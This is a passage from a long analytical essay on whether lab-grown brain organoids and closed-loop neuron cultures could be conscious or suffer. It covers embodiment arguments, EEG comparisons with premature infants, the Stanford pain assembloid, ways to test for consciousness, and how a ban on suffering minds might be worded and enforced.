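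They defend a more modest claim, the embodiment constraint: only a brain that has had a body, and has used it to sense and act on the world, has a real chance of being conscious. They want this to persuade even people who think consciousness depends entirely on what happens inside the head. Even if pain is just a certain pattern of brain activity, someone still has to say which patterns count, because brains are also active during epileptic seizures, dreamless sleep and deep sedation, when most researchers think there is little or no experience. The only brains known to produce the right patterns belong to organisms with a history of sensing and acting. So the burden of proof, they argue, falls on anyone who thinks an isolated organoid could produce those patterns. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered a written word might conceivably be able to read,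 but in fact only those who have spent a long time with words can do it.

They also argue from how the brain develops. Genes lay down a rough plan of its connections, and activity from the body and the senses then strengthens some and prunes others. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten have permanently blurred vision and difficulty perceiving shapes. An adult who develops cataracts and has them removed decades later sees normally straight away.

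The cataract evidence supports less than Croxford and Bayne need. A child born with cataracts is conscious, so the case shows that a lack of input distorts one kind of experience, not that it prevents experience altogether. They reach the stronger conclusion by stressing how completely isolated an organoid is, which is reasonable but an extrapolation. The argument from known cases has a similar weakness. Until recently every brain grew inside an organism, so no brain without a body could have been among the known conscious ones, even if such a brain could be conscious.

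Dreams look like a counterexample, because a dreaming brain is largely cut off from the world. Croxford and Bayne reply that dreaming brains all have a long history of contact with it. They say the same about patients who have an experience when an electrode stimulates their cortex, and add that nobody has evidence that stimulating a piece of face-recognising cortex in a dish would produce an experience of a face. This reply is good, but it suggests that past contact matters because it builds the right wiring, not because contact has to continue during the experience. If a laboratory produced similar wiring another way, the absence of a body would matter much less.

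### Nothing to represent

Many theories hold that a conscious experience represents something, such as a red apple or an injured foot, but they disagree about what makes a representation conscious. Some say it becomes conscious when it is available to guide thought and action, and others say it becomes conscious when the brain monitors it. Croxford and Bayne conclude that only systems that represent things are candidates for consciousness, and they doubt that isolated organoids represent anything.

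Their reason is that something counts as a representation only if something else uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone treats it as one. Likewise, firing in an organoid might resemble the firing that stands for a hand in a human brain, but no other process in the organoid uses it to find out about a hand or to move one.

One objection is that the organoid might inherit its meanings from the brain region it resembles. The human cortex contains a map of the body's surface, and an organoid with the same map might still represent the body, even if wrongly. Croxford and Bayne answer that such maps don't mature without signals from a body. They add that a 3D-printed model of the map would have the right layout but represent nothing.

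It is hard to say what counts as use. Neurons in an organoid constantly respond to one another, and it is not obvious why responding to another cell's signal doesn't count as using it. Croxford and Bayne presumably want the use to contribute to something like behaviour or thought, but they don't say how much it must contribute.

Some theories also reject the premise, including the view that conscious states are identical to brain states and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts work as a whole. Christof Koch, a leading advocate of integrated information theory, has suggested that certain organoids would probably score high enough to count as conscious. Croxford and Bayne reply that anyone who takes precautions on these grounds should also take them for thermostats, since the theory allows thermostats to be conscious. This reply works against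 integrated information theory but not against someone who identifies consciousness with brain states, who has no reason to worry about thermostats and some reason to look hard at living neurons. The case against that person depends entirely on the embodiment constraint.

### A culture that plays a game

Croxford and Bayne leave organoids implanted in animals or connected to a robot or computer out of their argument, and say the case for precaution may be strong for these. DishBrain was a flat culture, not an organoid, but it had this kind of connection, which raises the question of whether either of their premises would still exempt it.

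DishBrain's "body" was a paddle, and moving it changed the pulses that the cells received, which is a very simple kind of sensing and acting. The premise also requires a history, and DishBrain had almost none. Its sessions lasted twenty minutes, and the cultures seemed to start learning afresh each time. An infant at birth has had months of unbroken feedback from its own movements. A CL1 could supply a history of similar length, and a young organoid that received signals while its wiring was still forming could be shaped more by its history.

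The representation premise gives even less protection. Cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball did not improve, so the information must have affected the movement of the cultures that did receive it. In a minimal sense, those cultures used a signal that stood for the ball. But a thermostat also uses the bend of a metal strip, which stands for the temperature, to switch on the heating, and Croxford and Bayne count laptops and self-driving cars as clear cases of representational systems. Meeting the condition therefore removes one objection to the claim that a culture is conscious but adds hardly any evidence for it.

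It also matters whether the neurons or the software use the signals. In the Doom demonstration, the neurons may have done little more than pass noisy signals between two pieces of software. The organoids that helped a machine read Braille received signals about the world, but their responses never changed what they received next, so they are more like the isolated organoids that Croxford and Bayne describe than like DishBrain.

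DishBrain's simple structure and poor play, rather than its isolation, therefore rule it out as a candidate. A better-structured tissue in the same loop could not be ruled out on those grounds. This complicates the ban, because the case for calling an organoid a mind could depend on what it is connected to, even when the cells are identical. An inspector would have to examine the equipment as well as the cells.

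### Brain waves

The result that raised the most concern came from Muotri's laboratory at the University of California San Diego. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain network*, recorded from organoids every week for about ten months, using a plate with 64 electrodes in each of its eight wells. The organoids resembled only the cortex.

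At two months the organoids were mostly silent, with a burst of synchronised firing about every twenty seconds. From four months each burst contained further peaks, at two to three per second. By ten months the gaps between bursts had become irregular. Drugs that block glutamate, the main chemical by which neurons excite one another, abolished the bursts. A drug that blocks GABA, a chemical that usually quietens neurons, removed the extra peaks but left the bursts. So the rhythm depended on cells signalling to one another through working connections, and simpler balls of neurons did not produce it.

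Premature babies show a similar pattern of long quiet stretches and bursts of strong waves on an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp. The team took 567 data points from public recordings of 39 premature babies, made between 24 and 38 weeks after the mother's last period. Of the 23 features measured in each recording, the team kept the 12 it could sensibly compute for an organoid, most of them about the timing and length of the bursts.

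They then trained a regression model to estimate a baby's age from those features and applied it to the organoid data without further training. Its estimates were poor for organoids less than 25 weeks old. After that, the average estimate followed the organoids' real age much better, though individual estimates varied widely. The estimates rose significantly with true age for the organoids and for babies whose data the team had held back from training, but not for flat cultures of human neurons, cultures of mouse neurons or cultures of human fetal brain cells.

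In this careful test, organoids and babies seem to partly share a developmental timetable. The number of bursts per hour increased with age in both, for instance, but other features did not match, such as the median length of a burst, which differed in both value and trend. The fetal cells failed the test even though they came from a real human brain, and the test may also pass tissue that is unlike a brain in most other respects.

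None of the 12 features measures consciousness. Croxford and Bayne point out that nobody has shown that the babies' bursts are part of consciousness rather than preparation for later abilities. Nobody knows when a developing human first becomes conscious, so even a perfect match with a baby at 28 weeks would not settle whether the organoid is conscious. Trujillo and colleagues deny any "functional equivalence" between their organoids and a full cortex, and note that the tissue is about a million times smaller than a human brain. They also write that the ethics of larger and more complex organoids deserve attention.

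Muotri went further in public. He told IFLScience, in *Brain organoids grown in lab show neural activity similar to preterm infants*, that the algorithm "can no longer distinguish" a baby's EEG from organoid data. But the published model estimated age and was never used to tell babies from organoids, so it could not have failed at that. The same year, he told *The New York Times* that some colleagues were sure organoids would never be conscious and that he was no longer so sure.

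His doubt may be reasonable even though that description of the evidence was too strong. He told IFLScience that the waves arise from a genetic programme and need no cues from the womb. That somewhat weakens the case for the embodiment constraint, because a pattern once seen only in developing brains formed without a body. How much it weakens the case depends on how much of the wiring that matters for consciousness also forms automatically, which no one knows. A recent review, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, sides with Muotri on the broader question. It says a growing group of neuroscientists and philosophers has dismissed the concern as unscientific since 2020, and calls the dismissal premature.

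### Light and extra regions

Organoids are also losing some of the limitations on which the dismissal relied. In 2017 Giorgia Quadrato and colleagues kept organoids alive for more than nine months and found cells resembling the light receptors of the eye. According to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*, these cells had light-sensitive proteins and responded to light. Most organoids have no senses, but these had something like one. It wasn't sight, because they had no lens to form an image and no muscles to turn towards the light. Researchers have also attached retinal and spinal organoids to brain organoids, and Croxford and Bayne accept that such combinations can have sensory and motor abilities.

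Multi-region organoids address a different limitation. In *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems* (2025), Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues in Kathuria's laboratory separately grew three kinds of organoid: one resembling the cerebrum, one the midbrain and hindbrain, and one the lining of blood vessels. They joined the three in a gel on day 20 and studied the combined organoid at day 60. They pooled data from its cells with published data from human embryos and grouped the cells by which genes were active. The organoid's cells appeared in 80% of the groups.

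The 80% figure refers to cell types, and an organoid can have most of a fetal brain's cell types without those cells being assembled into a brain. The comparison embryos were also only at a stage reached roughly four to six weeks after conception. The organoid's firing increased between days 35 and 65, which the team interprets as a sign that its regions had become functionally connected, but the differences in network activity between it and simpler organoids were not statistically significant. The organoid also lacked complete blood vessels and the long fibres that connect distant regions of a brain.

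The neuroscientist Björn Merker argues that structures in the midbrain can support consciousness without a cortex. Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning suggested in 2021 that, if he is right, there would be reason to suspect that an organoid with a working midbrain is conscious. Croxford and Bayne think this misreads Merker. On their reading, the midbrain supports consciousness because it combines information about the state of the body with information about the surroundings, and an isolated midbrain organoid has neither. If so, including midbrain tissue in a multi-region organoid does little by itself to make consciousness more likely. Connecting that tissue to sensors and something to control would do more, for the same reason that a closed loop does.

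### The honeybee

Larger organoids have as many neurons as a honeybee, about a million. The comparison makes people uneasy because bees can find their way home over kilometres, learn which flowers are worth visiting, and use a dance to tell their nestmates the direction and distance to food. Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid* reports 6 to 7 million neurons in multi-region organoids, but that figure may include other kinds of cell, since it is well above the Asilomar report's estimate for larger organoids.

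But the number of neurons is a bad guide to consciousness. About four-fifths of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people born without one are conscious, though they have trouble with movement and speech. A person under deep anaesthesia has as many neurons as the same person awake. Consciousness probably requires some minimum number of neurons, since a handful of cells can't do very much, but above that minimum the arrangement of the cells matters more.

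A bee's brain has separate regions for vision and smell, others that link what the bee senses to reward, and another that helps it steer, all connected to its eyes, antennae, wings and legs. An unguided organoid puts cell types in random places, grows some regions twice and leaves others out, as Croxford and Bayne note. A guided organoid is more regular but usually resembles a single region. An organoid with a million neurons, about as many as a bee has, is therefore much less organized than the bee's brain, though some of its parts have begun to connect.

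Comparing organoids to bees would prove little even if the two were alike, because nobody has settled whether bees are conscious. But it would be inconsistent to ban organoids for having as many neurons as a bee without also addressing beekeeping, since beekeepers deliberately breed bees by the thousand.

### Islands of awareness

In 2020, Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini gave the name "island of awareness" to a stream of experience that receives nothing from the body or the outside world and cannot be expressed in action. A conscious organoid in an ordinary dish would be an extreme case. Bayne now thinks organoids are unlikely to be islands of awareness.

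Human patients offer the nearest thing to a test. When drugs don't control severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes perform a hemispherotomy, which cuts almost all the connections between the diseased half of the brain and everything else but leaves that half in the skull. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* presents these patients as a rare opportunity, since organoids and brains kept alive outside the body are much harder to study.

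The findings so far are mixed. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports that, while the patient is awake, the isolated cortex produces slow waves like those of deep sleep, which suggests that it has little or no experience. But two brain-scanning studies found that the isolated half keeps its networks, including the default mode network, which is active in people at rest. One study presents this as a sign of a lower level of consciousness, and the other raises the possibility of an island of awareness. The slow-wave paper leaves open whether the isolated half has a consciousness separate from the patient's.

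Organoids are a much less promising case than an isolated hemisphere, which is a fully formed half of a human brain that spent years attached to a body. The embodiment constraint therefore doesn't exclude the hemisphere. If the hemisphere turned out to be conscious, that would show that consciousness can continue without input, but not that it can start without input, as it would have to in an organoid. Slow waves were also the strongest rhythm in the organoids in Muotri's laboratory, at one to four per second. That range dominates deep sleep, so such a rhythm is no sign of being awake.

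### Testing a dish

We infer that other people are conscious mostly from what they say and do. An ordinary organoid does nothing that could count as an action. One in a closed loop produces something like behaviour, but the researchers decide what it means. If DishBrain's programmers had swapped the two groups of electrodes that steered the paddle, the same firing would have moved it the other way, and a good move would have become a mistake. So even skilled play would partly reflect the programmers' choices.

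Doctors have found ways to test for consciousness in patients who can't respond, but these are hard to apply to organoids. Some patients who seem unconscious can imagine a scene or direct their attention when asked, and a scanner detects the change, but an organoid can't understand the request. In another test, used on brain-damaged patients, newborns and fetuses, researchers play a pattern of sounds, break the pattern and look for a particular late wave in the brain's response. Organoids can't hear, though a laboratory could presumably replace the sounds with patterns of electrical pulses. The response would be hard to interpret, because even a flat culture of neurons adapts to regular and irregular pulses.

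The most promising candidate needs neither hearing nor obedience. Massimini and his colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complicated the brain's response is to a single magnetic pulse through the skull. They record the response by EEG and mark each place in the cortex, at each moment, with a 1 if it responded significantly and a 0 if it did not. They then see how far a computer can compress the resulting grid of ones and zeros. The formula they published in 2013 is

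PCI = C × log₂(N) / (N × H)

where N is the number of entries in the grid, C is the number of distinct patterns that the compression program finds, and H is the entropy of the entries, which corrects for how many are ones. A pulse that stays local, or sets off the same wave everywhere, gives a repetitive grid and a low score. In an awake brain the pulse travels through many regions that respond differently, which gives a high score. In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the dividing line at 0.31, using people who could report whether they had been conscious.

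The method would transfer quite easily, since electrodes can deliver a pulse to an organoid and record the response. Colombi and colleagues published a study of this kind of complexity in cortical cultures in 2021. The score is harder to interpret, because the value of 0.31 is meaningful only because people could say what they had experienced, and no organoid can. A culture might score 0.4 because its wiring is complicated, without having any experience, or score 0.1 and have some simple experience that the index misses. Giving an organoid an anaesthetic would not solve the problem, since a lower score would show that the drug simplifies the tissue's responses but not whether there had been any experience to lose.

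In *‘Consciousnessoids’* (2021), Lavazza discusses ways of measuring organoid activity and considers deliberately joining separately grown regions to study how consciousness arises. He suggests that it might be better to use organoids from other primates than human ones for this work, but notes that those too could become conscious and feel pain. The obvious way to calibrate a test for conscious tissue is to make some, which the ban would forbid if the tissue could suffer.

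Croxford and Bayne think choosing a theory won't get round this, because a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness and none has general support. They instead recommend that researchers start with a rough list of which things are conscious, look for signs that fit it, use the signs to correct the list, and repeat. Organoids would come late in that process, well after infants, unresponsive patients and isolated hemispheres. Current tests can't establish whether an isolated human hemisphere is conscious, so they are unlikely to work on a four-millimetre organoid.

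## What would count as suffering in a dish

Even if a test showed that an organoid was conscious, the ban would apply only if some of what the organoid felt was bad. Pain is the obvious example of suffering, and "Can organoids feel pain?" was among the questions at the Asilomar meeting, according to Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026). But pain in a person combines several things that can occur separately in a dish.

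### Signals, experiences and bad experiences

Nerve tissue can signal harm without a brain. The review *Modelling skeletal pain harnessing tissue engineering* describes a spinal-cord organoid on a chip, containing sensory neurons, that responds to things that would hurt a person: mustard oil, heat, velvet ant venom, and capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. On the chip, the signal goes no further than a piece of spinal cord, so the tissue detects harm but almost certainly feels nothing.

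An experience can be neutral, and even pain can lose its unpleasantness. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula (a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain), can describe a pinprick's location and strength but are not bothered by it. Some patients on morphine similarly say that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it.

Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, distinguish sentience from "a mere sensory experience without positive or negative evaluations" for legal purposes. They suggest that if organoids ever become conscious, neutral experience will probably come first. An organoid that resembles only cortex might experience something like faint light or sound, but have no circuits to make it pleasant or distressing. If a being's welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, an experimenter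 could not make such an organoid worse off.

Kataoka and colleagues report the view that neutral experience may matter morally in its own right, and the idea that welfare could include using one's basic senses or having a body to use them with. Either could justify protecting an organoid, but not under a ban on suffering.

A stronger reply is that there may be no neutral stage, in which an organoid is conscious but feels nothing good or bad. Neuroscientists such as Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms have argued that feelings like pain, fear and hunger are the oldest form of consciousness, so the first conscious organoid might feel good or bad from the start. But they trace these feelings to the brainstem and midbrain, which a cortical organoid lacks. A purely cortical organoid is therefore a poor candidate for suffering on either view, but we can't say the same of multi-region organoids that include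 midbrain tissue.

Suffering includes more than pain. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, note that the brain has no pain receptors but the membranes around it, the meninges, do, so an organoid without meninges might not feel pain. But they suggest that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation. In that case a laboratory could cause suffering just by leaving the organoid in its incubator.

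It is unclear whether something that has never sensed anything would miss sensation. Phantom pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, raises a similar question about the role of past sensation. In Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain* (September 2025), the Johns Hopkins neuroscientist Boyd Lomax argues from phantom pain that an organoid with the right internal wiring could feel pain without any outside signal. Christopher Wood, a bioethics researcher at Zhejiang University, answers that phantom pain might depend on remembering the limb. A minority of people born without a limb do report feeling one, which is some evidence for Lomax's argument, although unlike organoids they have a whole brain and the rest of a body.

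### The pain pathway from Stanford

In April 2025 Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi, Sergiu Pasca and colleagues at Stanford reported a four-part assembloid that models the pathway carrying signals from the skin to the cortex (Goldman 2025, *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*). A sensory organoid stands in for the clusters of nerve cells beside the spine that receive signals from the skin. The other three parts resemble the back part of the spinal cord, the thalamus, and the area of cortex that registers touch and other bodily sensations.

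Each organoid was a little under 2.5 millimetres across and contained close to a million cells. The team laid the four side by side, and after about 100 days they had fused into a sausage shape about a centimetre long with nearly 4 million cells. Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, gives the time as 200 days, which may include growing the separate organoids. An adult human brain has about 170 billion cells, more than 42,000 times as many as the fused organoids.

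Waves of activity were already running spontaneously from the sensory organoid through the spinal and thalamic ones to the cortical one. When the team added capsaicin to the sensory organoid, waves started immediately. *Decoding Pain*, a review of laboratory models of pain, reports that the team also used αβ-meATP, which imitates a chemical that leaks from damaged cells.

The team then altered a gene for Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and is plentiful in the sensory neurons outside the brain. *Targeting Nav Channels for Pain Relief* describes several painful conditions that overactive versions of the channel cause in people. One is erythromelalgia, or "man-on-fire syndrome", which causes "searing, burning, scalding pain in response to mild warmth", according to a researcher quoted in WBHM's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs*. People whose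 Nav1.7 does not work feel no pain at all, which is dangerous because they don't notice injuries.

| Version of Nav1.7 | In people | In the assembloid |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary pain | Spontaneous waves, and more of them after capsaicin |
| Overactive | Severe pain, sometimes from mild warmth | More frequent spontaneous waves |
| Not working | No pain | Sensory neurons still fire, but the four parts no longer fire in step |

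The team had not expected the last result. Without the channel, the sensory neurons still responded to the irritant, but the coordinated wave disappeared. Losing the channel seems to stop the sensory neurons from engaging the rest of the circuit.

The waves closely match the patients' pain, as we would expect if the assembloid is simply a good model of how the signal gets delivered. The match therefore doesn't show that the waves are pain.

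Pasca says that the assembloids "don't 'feel' any pain", mainly because they lack the other brain regions that make pain unpleasant. Brain stimulation in awake patients gives this good independent support. Surgeons who stimulate the cortex rarely cause pain, and the few places that do produce it are mostly in or near the insula, not in the area the assembloid imitates. Guo-li Ming, a University of Pennsylvania neuroscientist who was not involved, told WBHM that people have two major pathways carrying pain signals to the brain and the model has only one. On the standard account, the assembloid reproduces the pathway that conveys where a pain is and how strong it is, while the missing one has more to do with how unpleasant it is.

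Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, told Sitaraman that assembloids "cannot model the pain experience". Sitaraman writes that the descending pathway, which runs from the brain back to the spinal cord, creates the feeling of pain, and that the circuit lacks this pathway. Textbooks usually describe the pathway as turning pain signals up or down, so its absence is probably a weaker reason to doubt that the circuit feels pain than the missing brain regions are.

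Pasca also points out that the assembloids resemble an early stage of fetal development. Koplin and Savulescu cite estimates that consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of pregnancy and pain perception at around 30, and they treat 20 weeks as the earliest plausible date. But this reason to doubt that assembloids can suffer may not last, because Pasca's laboratory is trying to make them mature faster.

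The philosopher Andrea Lavazza told Live Science that assembloids could feasibly feel pain if they had the necessary circuitry, even without pain-sensing neurons. This is consistent with Pasca's view, since the Stanford assembloid has those neurons but lacks the circuitry for unpleasantness. Both men think the circuitry is what matters, but they could still disagree about how much of it is needed, and nobody knows the answer.

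Scientists also have reasons to add the missing parts. Bannister would like a model that includes the descending pathway because it would show how the brain regulates pain signals. Each addition would make the model more useful for understanding chronic pain, but would also weaken Pasca's assurance a little.

### Training as punishment

Closed-loop experiments raise a different worry because they use signals that look like punishment and reward. DishBrain's cultures received random pulses after missing the ball, and the organoid in the Neuroplatform's dopamine experiment received dopamine when it fired more. It matters for the ban whether the punishment feels bad. A twenty-minute DishBrain session could include up to 150 misses and ten minutes of random pulses, so if the pulses hurt, the culture could have been in pain for up to half the session.

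The alternative is that "punishment" and "reward" are only names for signals that change connections. Many models of learning in the brain use a rule like this one:

Δw = η × x × y × M

Here Δw is the change in the strength of a connection, x and y are the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and η sets the speed of learning. M is how far a chemical such as dopamine is above or below its usual level. Connections that were just active get stronger when M is positive and weaker when it is negative. Researchers call M "reward", but the name has no effect on how the rule works.

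Neurons in a dish also learn without anything resembling reward. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, researchers grew cells from the cortex of rat embryos over 64 electrodes and sent pulses through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources, which switched on and off independently, determined the pattern of pulses. The neurons came to respond selectively over sessions of about four minutes, and drugs altered both their responses and their later learning. The pulses did not depend on what the neurons did, so they could not have punished wrong answers, and the changed connections between neurons are therefore no evidence of feeling.

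Dopamine is a poor guide to pleasure even in whole animals. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when they tasted sugar, which suggests that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking. Dopamine also works as part of a circuit, in which neurons in the midbrain release it into the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions. The Neuroplatform organoid was a ball of forebrain tissue that got its dopamine from the surrounding liquid. Other laboratories have joined striatal and midbrain organoids to rebuild loops that regulate motivated behaviour, according to *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders*. These joined organoids would be a better place to look for something like reward. If dopamine did feel good, the ban would not forbid releasing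 it, though it might forbid withholding it.

*Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) gives the best argument that the training signals could amount to suffering. It combines the free energy principle, the theory Kagan and colleagues rely on in their DishBrain paper, with the work of Solms, who has developed that principle into a theory of consciousness with Karl Friston, a co-author of the DishBrain paper. In Solms's view, feelings are how an organism registers whether its free energy is rising or falling, and a rise feels bad. If he is right, training neurons by raising their free energy after each mistake makes them feel bad, provided they feel anything. Milford and colleagues accept that DishBrain itself may not be conscious, but think that refined versions very possibly could be, and they recommend caution.

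This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts both theories, but someone can use the free energy principle to explain learning while rejecting Solms's account of feeling. Kagan's group separates responding to stimuli from conscious experience and cites patients with blindsight, who can respond to objects they do not consciously see. Solms also ties feeling to the upper brainstem and to the needs of a body, and a flat layer of cortical cells has neither.

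DishBrain's results also fit the argument poorly. If surprise is what feels bad, silence after a miss should have been a harsher punishment than random pulses, because silence left the firing more disordered. But the cultures learned less from silence.

### Avoidance, trade-offs and painkillers

Biologists face a similar question with animals that can't describe their pain, and they have worked out some tests that might transfer.

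Simple avoidance is the least informative, because the free energy principle predicts it for a single cell. Flexible avoidance would be more informative. A rat that has learned that a tone comes before a shock will run, jump or press a lever to escape, whichever works. Researchers could train a culture to prevent random pulses by moving a paddle up, then change the game so that only a different response prevents them. If the culture adapted much faster than an untrained one, that would suggest the pulses mattered to the network beyond one trained reaction. DishBrain's cultures seemed to start afresh in each session, so they would probably fail this test.

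Trade-offs are better evidence of suffering than avoidance alone. Robert Elwood and his colleagues gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. Crabs in a shell of a species they preferred tolerated stronger shocks before leaving, and crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to leave. A plain reflex would not depend on the quality of the shell or the danger outside. A laboratory could run a similar test on cultured neurons by making them give up something they had learned to obtain in order to avoid random pulses, then varying both the loss and the strength of the pulses. If the culture gave up more to avoid stronger pulses, it would seem to be weighing the two on a common scale. That would still not prove that it felt anything, because a few lines of code can make the same kind of trade-off.

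Painkillers could provide the most specific evidence, but a drug that merely quietens the tissue shows nothing. According to *Decoding Pain*, the Stanford team applied NBQX and APV, which block glutamate receptors, to its assembloids. Drugs like these stop neurons from passing on signals of any kind, including those unrelated to pain. It would be more informative if a drug such as morphine left the waves of activity unchanged but made the tissue do less to avoid them, since that would resemble patients who still notice their pain but don't mind it.

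Researchers could also let the tissue dose itself with a painkiller. Lame chickens eat more of a feed that contains a painkiller than healthy chickens do, and the lamer they are, the more they eat. Jordan and colleagues already have a way to release a chemical with a flash of light when an organoid fires in a certain pattern. A laboratory could let two assembloids, one with normal Nav1.7 and one with the overactive version, release a painkiller this way and see whether the overactive one released more. The experiment would need a control with an inactive drug, because the overactive tissue fires more anyway and might trigger the light by accident.

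All of these tests need tissue that can act, and the Stanford assembloid has no way to do anything about its signals. Researchers would have to connect it to a closed loop first, which would also make it a more plausible candidate for consciousness. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because an organoid might suffer but be unable to learn the task.

### Able to suffer and made to suffer

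A person in dreamless sleep has the capacity to suffer but isn't suffering. A ban on suffering minds could therefore mean either of two rules. A capacity ban would forbid creating a mind that can suffer. An infliction ban would allow such minds but forbid making them suffer.

| Case | Capacity ban | Infliction ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford assembloid as it is | Probably permits it | Probably permits it, with or without capsaicin |
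| The same with working circuits for unpleasantness | Forbids growing it | Permits growing it, forbids adding capsaicin without an anaesthetic |
| The same circuits and overactive Nav1.7 | Forbids growing it | Probably forbids growing it, because the waves need no irritant |
| DishBrain | Probably permits it | Probably permits it |
| A sentient organoid in a closed loop | Forbids growing it | Permits it if the training signals don't feel bad |

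A laboratory could grow a sentient assembloid with normal Nav1.7, never expose it to an irritant, and arguably never hurt it. But tissue with the overactive variant produces waves of neural activity by itself. If those waves were painful, growing the tissue would be enough to cause pain, just as the variant alone can cause great pain in a person.

An infliction ban would regulate the training signal. A company could comply by replacing random pulses with some other feedback, but the training might then work less well, because DishBrain's cultures improved significantly only with the full feedback. A capacity ban would regulate the tissue, whatever signal it received. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* argues that organoids would probably become sentient if they were continually stimulated with suitable patterns. Few researchers hold that view, but if it is right,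 training could itself create the capacity, and tissue that was lawful at the start might be unlawful by the end.

The ban's wording, "a mind that suffers", falls between the two rules. It clearly covers an assembloid that is in pain because of how someone built it. It less clearly covers a healthy one that someone else hurts a year later, because creating the mind and hurting it were separate acts.

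An infliction ban sounds more reasonable than a capacity ban because it doesn't rule out having children or breeding mice, but it would be much harder to enforce. An inspector would need to know what the tissue was feeling during each experiment and, if Koplin and Savulescu are right about sensory deprivation, between experiments too. Under a capacity ban, the inspector would only have to judge what kind of tissue it was, perhaps by comparing it with a 20-week fetal brain, which is crude but feasible.

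Koplin and Savulescu mention editing an organoid's genes so that it can't feel pain or other unpleasant states, which would comply with a capacity ban. Disabling the Nav1.7 channel shows that an edit can disrupt the pain signal. But any suffering from sensory deprivation would not depend on that channel, and an assembloid that can't carry pain signals is little use for most research on pain signaling. Much of that research doesn't need felt pain, though, because researchers can measure the signals whether or not anything feels them. Pasca, for example, hopes to find drugs that stop the sensory organoid from setting off excessive waves and that, unlike addictive opioids, don't act on the brain's reward circuits.

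Some ethicists would allow much more than either ban. *Organoid Ethical Typology* discusses whether to refuse sentient organoids altogether or accept them where their suffering is negligible compared with the benefit to people. Koplin and Savulescu, adapting principles from animal research, would allow even severe long-term suffering if a critically important purpose required it. Lavazza told Live Science that he doesn't think growing conscious organoids would be unethical, since scientists already experiment on conscious animals such as mice.

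One problem with the ban is that it would protect assembloids more strictly than mice. With a committee's approval, a researcher can inject capsaicin into a mouse's paw. Under an infliction ban, the same researcher could not apply it to an assembloid that could feel even slight discomfort, and under a capacity ban could not grow that assembloid at all. Some of the work would presumably go back to animals, whose pain pathways differ from ours and whose pain is much less in doubt.

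## What expert bodies say about organoid sentience and when to act

Nobody can prove whether a piece of neural tissue suffers, so a ban that required proof would never apply. If any suspicion were enough, the ban would cover the flat cultures that laboratories have grown for decades, because under at least one theory of consciousness even very simple systems could have a little experience. A usable ban therefore needs a threshold, an agreed amount of evidence at which people must treat tissue as though it could suffer.

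Five expert groups have reported on organoids since 2021. All judged present-day organoids unlikely to be sentient, and none set a threshold. The most definite proposals come from a few philosophers, who disagree about which tissue to worry about first.

### The brainstem rule

Jonathan Birch sets out the best-known approach in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy that affects the system, and it must be rich enough for people to work out what could harm the system and design precautions.

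The first condition can be met even if sentience is unlikely. A possibility can be realistic because one serious theory with some evidence behind it suggests sentience, even if most researchers prefer another theory. The second condition excludes cases in which nobody would know what to do. A laboratory has no way to act on a suspicion that a culture has a feeling unlike any of ours. If the tissue contains a working pain pathway, however, the laboratory at least knows that capsaicin is a likely problem and an anaesthetic a possible remedy.

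Birch uses a second step to decide what people may do to tissue that is a sentience candidate, in which they weigh possible precautions against their drawbacks. He wants ordinary citizens to take part, because the weighing depends on values as well as science. The ban has no such step, so using candidacy as its threshold would turn a reason for taking care into an absolute prohibition.

Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or grows connections into, a working brainstem that registers and ranks the organoid's needs, regulates its arousal and gives it cycles of sleep and waking. He hopes that researchers who disagree about consciousness can all accept this as a warning sign. Some, such as Merker, Panksepp and Solms, trace feeling to the brainstem, so they would think such an organoid might already feel something. Others place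 consciousness in the cortex but usually accept that the cortex needs a brainstem to keep it awake, so for them one of the main reasons to doubt that the organoid is sentient would be gone.

Sleep and waking are probably the easiest of these signs to look for. A laboratory could record from an organoid for several weeks and check whether it alternates between a slow, sleep-like rhythm and a more varied one while the liquid and the stimulation stay the same. The bursts and silences that Trujillo and colleagues recorded in cortical organoids are not such a cycle, because they alternated over seconds.

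Needs are harder to judge. An animal's brainstem monitors things such as carbon dioxide in the blood and speeds up breathing when the level is too high. An organoid's cells also need oxygen, but the incubator supplies it and the tissue cannot regulate the supply. On a strict reading, then, tissue would have to regulate something to qualify, which is a much more demanding test than having the right types of cell.

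Laboratories already grow brainstem organoids, but none is known to control the arousal of anything attached to it. A rule for living-neuron computers would also have to address software that did the brainstem's job, for instance by sending cortical tissue one pattern of pulses to keep it "awake" and another to let it "sleep".

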